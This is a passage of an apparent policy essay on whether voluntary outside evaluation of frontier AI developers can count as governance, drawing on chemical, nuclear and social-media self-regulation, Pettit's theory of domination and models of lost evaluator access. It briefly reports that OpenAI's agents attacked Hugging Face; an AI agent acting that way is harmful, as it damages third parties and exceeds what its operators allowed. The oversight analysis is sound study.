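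Balesni's account makes it unlikely that the dismissals caused the narrower terms. In the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer. So OpenAI was already offering much less than Altman had promised while the three still worked there, though they might have won better terms if they had stayed. OpenAI also had reasons to go ahead with the programme without them. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, and in the week of the announcement California sued the company over the summer's incidents.

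### A new leader at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also changed its leader in 2026. On 5 August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention the laboratory's safety framework in their messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

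*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers said DeepMind was losing some of its independence from Google. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The change may also have been smaller than it looked, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day, according to *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers).

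No public safety commitment seems to have weakened with the change. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that Google had not replaced its April 2026 framework by late September. At the end of that month, Google held back its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave the US government access first, according to the Slovenian news story *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. The model's 217-page safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But Mowshowitz, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

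Google's most controversial retreats came earlier, while Hassabis was still in charge. In February 2025 the company dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees later asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, had tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as an ally. Turner resigned in June, and Dean left on the day Hassabis stepped aside.

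Google changed its commitments under the previous leader and has so far left them in place under the new one, but four months is a short time, and a change in practice would be hard to see from outside. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and notes that it still relies on internal judgement.

### When new leaders cooperate more

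New leaders can also widen cooperation. The directors who took over after OpenAI's crisis created the Safety and Security Committee within six months. Altman sat on it at first, but by September 2024 he had left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and OpenAI director, was its chair. OpenAI's undertakings to California now protect the committee's powers, so the old board's defeat indirectly led to a safety body with better legal protection than the old board had.

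The US government's testing centre signed agreements with three more developers within weeks of Chris Fall becoming director. The agreements were probably in preparation before he arrived, so he may deserve only part of the credit.

Some turnover is healthy, because a contact who has worked with the same evaluator for years may become too fond of the arrangement to notice its faults. People who leave also take their habits to their next employer. Leike and another OpenAI alignment lead, John Schulman, for example, both went to Anthropic. But a leader can remove what a predecessor added voluntarily, as Fall's resignation and the centre's silence since June suggest.

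### What can outlast a person

Written terms help most when they settle questions a successor would otherwise have to guess at. In 2023, OpenAI could have specified in writing how many processors the Superalignment team would get each quarter and who would report a shortfall to the board. Its agreements with the new assessors are better. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the deal, and it will keep that right even if its main contact leaves. Written terms can also preserve a bad bargain, such as the list of approved employees, which will remain after the people who wrote it have left.

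An evaluator also needs several contacts, preferably in different departments. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI dismissed them together. A second contact on the security or legal staff would be more likely to keep their job after a dispute within the research team, and could tell a successor what the two sides had meant.

Making the board responsible for an arrangement gives someone senior a reason to notice when it lapses. For example, a company could require its directors to name an executive responsible for each access agreement, fill the post within 30 days of a departure, and publish any delay. The directors would need their own source of information. Toner complained that the board had depended on the chief executive for information about safety.

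Employees are often the first to see that a practice has lapsed, so they need protection when they report it. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They argued that whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline for staff concerns, but a hotline run by the company does little to reassure employees who fear the company.

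California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. METR is not one of the listed recipients, so the law would probably not protect an employee in Korbak's position, whose job is to talk to a private evaluator, for what he told that evaluator.

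## What voluntary schemes in other industries show

AI developers have made safety promises for only about three years, too short a time to see which arrangements last. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and social media companies have longer records, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

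Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes left the companies to set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, so a company could in theory have complied by saving office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

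In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so they could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of the same size and industry in the same year.

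Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

A second comparison, of total emissions before and after the programme began, is more informative. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 points for members. This gap remained significant with the stricter controls.

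Some of this may be because members reported their emissions more carefully or made the easy improvements earlier. The codes also covered more than emissions, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to non-members. But they found no sign that joining achieved its purpose of making companies clean up faster.

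### Why a scheme without sanctions attracts poor performers

King and Lenox also found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

Suppose membership costs $1 million a year in fees and paperwork. After an accident, a member can tell the court that it followed the industry's accepted practices, which saves it $20 million. A clean firm expects such an accident once in 50 years, so membership is worth $400,000 a year to it and it doesn't join. A dirty firm expects one every ten years, so membership is worth $2 million a year to it and it joins.

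Now suppose the association inspects its members and expels those that don't clean up. Cleaning up would cost the dirty firm another $3 million a year, so it stays out unless it has some other reason to clean up. The clean firm has more reason to join than before, because outsiders can now trust the badge.

Responsible Care's membership was less extreme than this. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, probably because they had valuable reputations to protect even if others did less. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms later joined in large numbers or that clean ones left in protest.

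*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two problems besides selection. One is moral hazard, where a firm joins and then makes less effort, and the other is free riding, where a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Frontier AI seems to suffer more from moral hazard than from selection. Nearly every major developer signed the Seoul commitments, including some that then published no safety framework, so signing is weak evidence that a developer is careful.

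The chemical industry later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's research helped the programme improve, according to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. But outsiders lost a way to question the industry. The association abolished its public advisory panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, as a former panel member recalls in *Environmental Ethics*.

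### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. INPO began with an annual budget of $11 million and planned to inspect every participating plant each year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

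Rees conducted more than 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main account of INPO. He judged the industry's safety practices before the accident to be appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. The title refers to the plant owners' dependence on one another, since an accident at the worst plant could ruin even the owners of well-run ones.

The operators depended on each other's safety financially as well as politically. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO is therefore voluntary only in a limited sense, because its members' shared interest came partly from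 this law.

INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. The teams give each plant a numerical grade. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, INPO can take unresolved problems to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a plant's shutdown or the replacement of its executives. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, puts the involvement of chief executives first among five reasons for INPO's success.

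The shared liability and the memory of the accident were not enough by themselves. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after a review by senior executives.

INPO could also report members to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC an assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

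Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) plays down federal authority and attributes INPO's influence to private criticism among executives. The two explanations can be reconciled, because an executive who expects the NRC to step in if INPO fails has a good reason to listen to INPO, even if the NRC rarely steps in.

The usual evidence of INPO's success is that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. This measures reliability better than safety. INPO also may not deserve all the credit, since owners earn more when a reactor runs more, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Because INPO covers every American nuclear plant, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The case for INPO is good, but it rests on interviews and a trend,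 which are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison behind the case against early Responsible Care.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential, but its findings affect the price of insurance and can reach a regulator with the power to close a plant. Secrecy does less harm when someone who can act on a bad report gets to read it, so INPO's example supports confidential AI evaluations only if their findings also reach someone with that power.

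### Whether inspection makes companies keep their promises

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions. Short and Toffel (2010) reach a more complicated conclusion in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which of those that had promised to police themselves improved their compliance.

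Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

The first two findings are compatible because routine inspection and a specific threat have different effects. A manager who expects an inspector every year has a continuing reason to keep the promise. One who signs because the regulator has just threatened the company may get what they want by signing, and then have less reason to keep it. The third finding suggests that getting a careless company to sign a pledge is unlikely to reform it.

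This evidence is also limited because regulators choose which facilities to watch, so the closely watched ones may differ from the rest in other ways. The facilities had also promised to police their compliance with an existing law, while AI developers often promise things that no law requires. But if surveillance matters even where a legal duty exists, a promise backed by neither surveillance nor a legal duty is likely to work less well.

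Short and Toffel's work suggests that governments should be careful about how they obtain promises. For example, agreements that AI developers made under pressure from the June export order may last only as long as that pressure does, particularly if no routine inspection follows.

### Twitter and Meta close their data

Social media companies used to let researchers collect posts through their APIs. Much of the early research on disinformation depended on this access, which Ulrike Klinger of the University of Amsterdam describes as voluntary and temporary.

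Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In 2023 the company ended free API access for academic researchers (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). That May it left the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement whose commitments included giving researchers better access to data. The code had no penalty for leaving, and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, could only point out that binding rules would apply from August.

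Musk's company, now called X, still sold the data, but it charged other customers at least $5,000 a month for the kind of access it offered researchers. That was more than a doctoral student could pay, though a university might pay it for one project.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, which sometimes embarrassed the company. Meta offered a replacement, but people had to apply to use it. Researchers lost a source they had built years of work on, and they had no right to object. Meta had not changed hands, so this kind of withdrawal can happen without a new owner.

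### How well the EU's right to data works

Breton was referring to the binding rules in the Digital Services Act, which *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes as the first law to give independent researchers a right to platform data. Article 40 of the Act creates two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU.

Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and likes, and the platform must give access "without undue delay". The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. They apply through a national regulator for non-public data, such as records of what each user saw. The regulator vets them and can then order the platform to supply the data.

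X showed how much a company can resist the first route. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that for five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three part-time employees handled the requests, and X sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

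In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In its decision, the Commission also clarified that platforms may not refuse researchers just because they work outside a university or outside the EU, and that taking more than two months over an application counts as undue delay, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*.

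Researchers can also go to court themselves. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free use of its API until the end of June to study risks to the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the group had lost an earlier case over German elections because it had waited too long to sue. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based, which makes the right much more useful to small organizations.

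In July the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, process applications faster and let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. An EU advisory board had called the overall plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) suspects that X may have made the offer only to avoid daily penalties. Even if X keeps to the plan, researchers will have waited more than three years for the access they were legally promised in 2023.

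The second route has been even slower. One team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. In February, the Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms, rejected the request on five of seven points, including the team's proof of its status and its independence from commercial interests (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Regulators, rather than platforms, have so far been the main obstacle on this route. Some caution is reasonable because records of what people saw can be very private.

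A researcher who gets access still depends on the platform for the data. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the research APIs left out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. A legal right to "data" does not determine which data a company collects or how it prepares them.

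Britain's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from online services. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands and lost on 30 October 2026. The companies complained of high costs, but the court wanted evidence of the extra burden that the demands themselves created (Legal 500, *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder*, 2026). Ofcom does not have to prove its academic status or compete for a platform's attention. But its power does little for independent researchers, who still face significant barriers to getting platform data in Britain (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

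Researchers' right of access under European law is still an improvement. They could only complain when Twitter ended free access in 2023, but after the law took effect, X had to pay a fine, obey a court and promise to change because it had obstructed them. The right may also cover AI products, because the EU has brought ChatGPT under the Act as a search engine.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

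Looking back on this research for the Tuck School of Business, King thinks effective schemes have an outside force to discipline members, an impartial check on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. INPO's history suggests that conditions in the industry itself also matter. The table compares INPO with Responsible Care in the 1990s and with frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier AI |
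|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| One company's failure costs the others | Yes, through insurance and reputation | Through reputation | Through reputation, weakly |
| Outside experts inspect every member | Yes | No | Some developers, on negotiated terms |
| A bad result has a set consequence | Yes, higher premiums | No | No |
| A regulator can step in | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | Partly |
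| Little competition between members | Yes | No | No |

Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. A handful of companies can watch one another and negotiate more easily than 160 can, although developers in China are outside the American testing agreements.

The second condition holds only partly for AI developers. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all, much as Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry. But smaller failures can help rivals. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI and not its competitors, which is fair but gives them little reason to police OpenAI. Nuclear operators, by contrast, would have had to help pay for one another's accidents.

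Inspection has improved since 2023, and METR and AISI have the expertise that a serious inspector needs. But it would be difficult to copy INPO's practice of using staff from other companies as inspectors. Power companies usually served different areas, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without learning how to take its customers. An Anthropic researcher inspecting OpenAI would see what OpenAI most wants to hide from a competitor.

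A bad review also has no predictable financial effect. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in November, but the company's shares still closed well above the offer price later that month, and some investors may have welcomed the acceleration METR described. There are no reports that any insurer raised Anthropic's premiums because of the criticism.

Governments can step in to some extent. California and the EU now have laws for frontier developers, and the US government has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model. But its June order against Anthropic did not follow from a published evaluation, whereas the NRC read an INPO assessment and inspected the plant before closing it. Short and Toffel associate steady surveillance with stronger promises and sudden threats with weaker ones, and the order was closer to a sudden threat.

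Competition may be the hardest condition to change. Developers could agree to punish a careless member, for instance by refusing to share security information with it. But King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its own members, so AI developers might need a government's permission to discipline one another.

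## Does oversight by permission count as governance?

Someone who favours voluntary oversight could admit that developers have broken promises and still point out that cooperation usually continued. Evaluators kept their access after harsh reviews, and testing agreements outlasted a change of president. The main argument against permission-based governance doesn't deny this. It has three premises:

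1. Governance must be able to constrain an actor when the actor's interests oppose the constraint.
2. Oversight by permission gives that actor a veto.
3. The veto is most tempting when the stakes are highest.

If all three are true, oversight by permission is weakest when the public most needs it, even if it works well the rest of the time. The argument doesn't depend on developers being dishonest, since an honest company can openly withdraw its permission.

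### Two developers with identical records

Suppose that for ten years two developers let an outside evaluator see the same kinds of models and records, equally early, and publish equally freely. Neither ever refuses a request. The first developer cooperates by choice and could stop at any time, while the second cooperates under a law that a court would enforce. If governance has to be able to constrain an unwilling actor, only the second developer is governed, but it isn't obvious that the difference matters to anyone.

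The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom bears on whether oversight by permission counts as governance. The rival view, which he attributes to Isaiah Berlin, is that people are free in a choice when nobody interferes with any of their options, as if every door stood open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will but happens not to. People still walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this domination, meaning subjection to another's will, even if the doorkeeper is benevolent.

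On this view, a developer that cooperates voluntarily decides whether the evaluator gets access. The evaluator has had ten good years, but only because the developer kept consenting. A developer bound by law can't refuse access this way, or at least a court can overrule it.

Pettit's theory concerns people's freedom, so the public matters more here than the evaluator, because the public bears the risk if a developer releases a dangerous model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the theory this way, using the test of whether the people a decision affects can in practice challenge, review and override it. Rost rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on this test, because developers revise them alone. He rates Britain's AISI one grade higher, as "strained", because developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time and the institute has no recourse.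 These are one person's ratings, and Rost says that another analyst could reasonably disagree about the borderline ones.

The theory's traditional example is a slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns his master's moods, stays on his good side and suffers less interference every year. His life improves, but most people would hesitate to say that he is becoming free. The comparison is limited because an evaluator can quit, but evaluators also learn what annoys a company. METR's staff have acknowledged that wanting to keep developers willing to cooperate affected some of their judgement calls. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may therefore have a clean record partly because evaluators were afraid to make some requests. The thought experiment rules out this explanation by assuming identical access, but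 a real record would leave it open.

A consequentialist, who judges arrangements only by their results, has a good reply. By assumption, both developers gave the same access, so the evaluators found the same dangers and the same people stayed safe. One developer could have refused, but that power left nobody worse off. According to the encyclopedia, critics since William Paley in 1785 have argued that talk of domination is an obscure way to describe how secure people are from interference. If they are right, a developer's power to refuse access matters only to the extent that the developer might use it.

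This reply is persuasive about the ten years that are over, but less so about the eleventh. A developer with a 5% chance of refusing in any given year would get through ten years without a refusal about 60% of the time, and one with a 25% chance would do so about 6% of the time. If cooperating suited the voluntary developer in all ten years, the record also doesn't show what it would do when cooperating didn't suit it. For the legally bound developer there is other evidence, such as the size of the fine and what courts did to companies that refused. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to ask who can end the oversight.

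Engineers reach a similar position without any theory of freedom. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them. Fifteen had commercial versions in production, but Ansari found that they were ready only if the company running the model cooperated and its users had modest abilities. Where the research didn't specify the conditions, he rated a mechanism against an uncooperative party, because a study of governance should not assume goodwill.

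The two philosophical positions still conflict when a voluntary arrangement is more reliable than a legal one. Suppose the voluntary arrangement fails 1% of the time, while the legal one fails 20% of the time because the regulator has hardly any staff. A consequentialist would choose the voluntary one. Someone who follows Pettit might choose it too, but would still see a real loss in that choice. For dangers like an engineered pathogen, the consequentialist seems right, since the victims gain nothing from somebody having had a legal duty to prevent it. The first premise is therefore most defensible as a claim about reliability, that governance should have a good chance of constraining a developer that would rather not be constrained. This is a matter of degree, because no law constrains everyone who resists it.

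### What it costs to refuse

Oversight by permission gives the developer a veto by definition. But the veto hardly matters if using it would do the developer too much harm, and defenders of voluntary arrangements think that reputation, staff and the threat of legislation can make the harm that great.

Developers' concern for their reputations probably protects an evaluator as prominent as METR from losing their cooperation. But a secret refusal, such as a silent exit from METR's four-company pilot, would not harm a developer's reputation. Rost points out that when a developer declines to give AISI a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Smaller cuts in cooperation are even harder to notice.

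Employees are hard to replace, so they can make it difficult for a developer to refuse oversight. But they don't always push for more oversight. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff used their power to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. An outside evaluator can't count on staff pressure or direct it.

The threat of legislation is the most serious of the three. Political scientists call it the shadow of hierarchy, meaning that companies regulate themselves because they expect the government to do it if they don't. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Héritier and Eckert, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. But once the voluntary agreements had headed off the legislation, the companies carried them out under only a weak threat. The two industries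 then differed in how well they kept their commitments, which Héritier and Eckert attribute largely to different market incentives.

A threat can also backfire, even when it is credible. When the European Union suddenly threatened to legislate for companies that move freight by a combination of road, rail and ship, the threat hindered their self-regulation.

The threat of regulation is uneven in frontier AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that governments chasing growth don't want to burden the industry, and that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. They expect rapid international progress only after a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to new nuclear safety norms. A developer that shares this expectation has a strong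 reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, but much less reason to worry about sending an evaluator fewer records.

How a regulator escalates matters as well as the size of its threat. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes an "enforcement pyramid". A regulator starts with persuasion, where it does most of its work. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Companies cooperate at the persuasion stage because they know the regulator can escalate.

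Braithwaite argues that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak because it can hardly ever use that sanction. For example, an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air won't do that over a minor breach, and the station knows this. The US government has been in roughly that position with AI developers. It can ask for cooperation, or it can do something like the June export order. It has few options in between for a developer that gives testers one week with a model instead of four. Developers can therefore get away with small refusals even when a large one would be dangerous for them.

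The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. Among 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues identified a group that almost never used its enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs. He admits that the data can't show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, also fits the pattern, because the regulator behind it seldom needed to step in.

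Braithwaite's theory also suggests that replacing permission with punishment has risks. He thinks a mostly punitive regulator destroys the goodwill of companies that meant to behave well and encourages them to hunt for loopholes, which leads to ever more detailed rules. He also thinks regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules, and AI changes faster than most technologies.

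The shadow of hierarchy is a slightly awkward defence of voluntary oversight. If developers cooperate because they fear legislation, much of the constraint comes from the threat of legislation, and a defender who relies on that threat has nearly conceded that governance needs something developers can't refuse. The defence also works only while the threat lasts. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a policy framework that, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, aimed to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier AI development and to override state laws on it.

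Pettit's objection applies to governments as well. According to the encyclopedia, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows control it or, on a second account, when the people subject to it do. The June order met neither condition very well, since the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. If a developer opens its models to testers because it fears another such order, it depends on officials' goodwill much as the testers depend on the developer's. The testers may get good access for a while, but they could lose it if officials change their minds.

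So the second premise needs a qualification. Oversight by permission does give the developer a veto, but factors outside the arrangement determine the consequences the developer faces for using it. At present, those consequences are mildest when the refusal is small and nobody hears about it.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best counterexample so far to the claim that developers will be most tempted to refuse to cooperate when the stakes are highest. The claim has some appeal, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* concluded in 2023 that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

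On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for the decision. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organizations, including providers of critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to help them fix their systems. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the company, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

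Just Security pointed out that no regulator had the authority to demand this, and that the public was therefore "relieved—rather than protected". It also argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. The June export order against the model's successors soon made that claim out of date.

Anthropic held a powerful model back from sale even though the stakes were very high and it had close competitors. By Amodei's estimate, it lost a significant part of its lead by waiting. This is evidence against a simple version of the third premise, which would predict that a developer always puts a powerful model on sale.

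However, the case tested Anthropic's restraint, and tested oversight only indirectly. No outside body told Anthropic to hold the model back, so it never had to decide whether to obey. Anthropic made the whole decision itself and, as far as outsiders can tell, made it well. In a harder test, which did not occur in April, an evaluator or government would want to stop a release that Anthropic considered safe, and Anthropic would have a reason to use its veto.

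Anthropic's interests were also mixed. A wide release would have brought in more revenue, but if criminals had used the model to attack hospitals, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably legislation. The restricted programme also made Anthropic useful to the US government while the two were fighting in court. These interests make the decision a less severe test of voluntary restraint, though no less admirable.

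Anthropic's written promises didn't produce the decision. A forum discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, quotes the company's statement that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". One reading is that the policy failed to catch a model too dangerous to release. A commenter there prefers the more charitable reading that the model posed specific threats the policy wasn't meant to cover. The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model, and another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed its deadline. If that is right, Anthropic was late in meeting an easy requirement of its policy, even though it made a difficult decision that the policy didn't require. This speaks well of the judgement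 of the people in charge that spring, but they may not be in charge next time, and it is poor evidence for company safety frameworks.

The restriction was also incomplete and temporary. Later in April, reports emerged that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card*, Fable 5's safeguards blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This looks like a sensible use of two months, but Anthropic alone decided when to end the restriction.

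Mythos shows that a developer can restrict a capability that endangers the public without losing much. Hacking ability is dangerous to sell to everyone, but a company can sell it to defenders and earn money and goodwill. AI that speeds up AI research, however, is most valuable to the company that built it, which can use it without releasing it, so restricting its release would do little to hurt the company or reduce the danger. An effective constraint would have to limit what the developer does internally, just when that work gives it an advantage over rivals. The repeated-game model of competition between developers also gives reason to expect cooperation to break down there, because a developer would gain more by defecting.

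The third premise should therefore be that the veto is most tempting when the developer has the most to lose from the constraint. This will often, but not always, be when the public has the most at stake. It is hard to tell how often from one case, particularly one that the public knows about because the company announced it. If a developer had quietly released a similar model after less thorough testing, there would be no comparable public account.

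### The chance that every developer stays covered

An evaluator who needs access to every developer has a harder problem, even if each developer is fairly reliable. Suppose that, for each of five developers, there is a 10% chance each year that outside evaluators lose access for part of the year. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate.

If the interruptions are independent, the chance that none of the five developers has one in a given year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Over three years it is 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or 21%. At the other extreme, a single cause, such as an order from the White House, could interrupt all five at once. The chance of no interruption is then 90% over one year and 73% over three. Reality is probably in between. The middle row of the table assumes a 4% annual chance of a shared shock and a 6.25% chance of a separate interruption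 at each developer, which keeps the total for each at 10%.

| Cause of interruptions | None in one year | None in three years | All five interrupted in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 21% | 0.001% |
| Partly shared | 70% | 34% | 4% |
| Perfectly shared | 90% | 73% | 10% |

Shared shocks make interruptions rarer but much worse, because evaluators lose access to every developer's models at once. If a single unexamined model could cause a catastrophe, frequent separate interruptions are the bigger problem. But if evaluators can learn something about one developer's model by studying another's, they can cope with losing access to one developer but not to all of them. The White House's request that two developers withhold new models from AISI was a shared shock, while the dismissal of METR's main contact at OpenAI was the kind of event that could interrupt access at only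 one company.

The calculation assumes the same chance of interruption every year, but a developer may be more likely to interrupt access when its model is dangerous. Suppose a developer has an unusually dangerous model one year in ten. If its chance of interrupting access is 5% in an ordinary year and 55% in a dangerous one, the average is still 10%. An evaluator who knew only the average would expect to have access nine years out of ten, but would lose it in more than half of the dangerous years, when access matters most.

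The timing of a gap in access also matters, because a month-long gap does little harm if no new model comes out that month. If a developer launches three major models a year at random times, a one-month gap will coincide with a launch roughly a quarter of the time. A developer that chooses when the gap happens can make it coincide with a launch every time.

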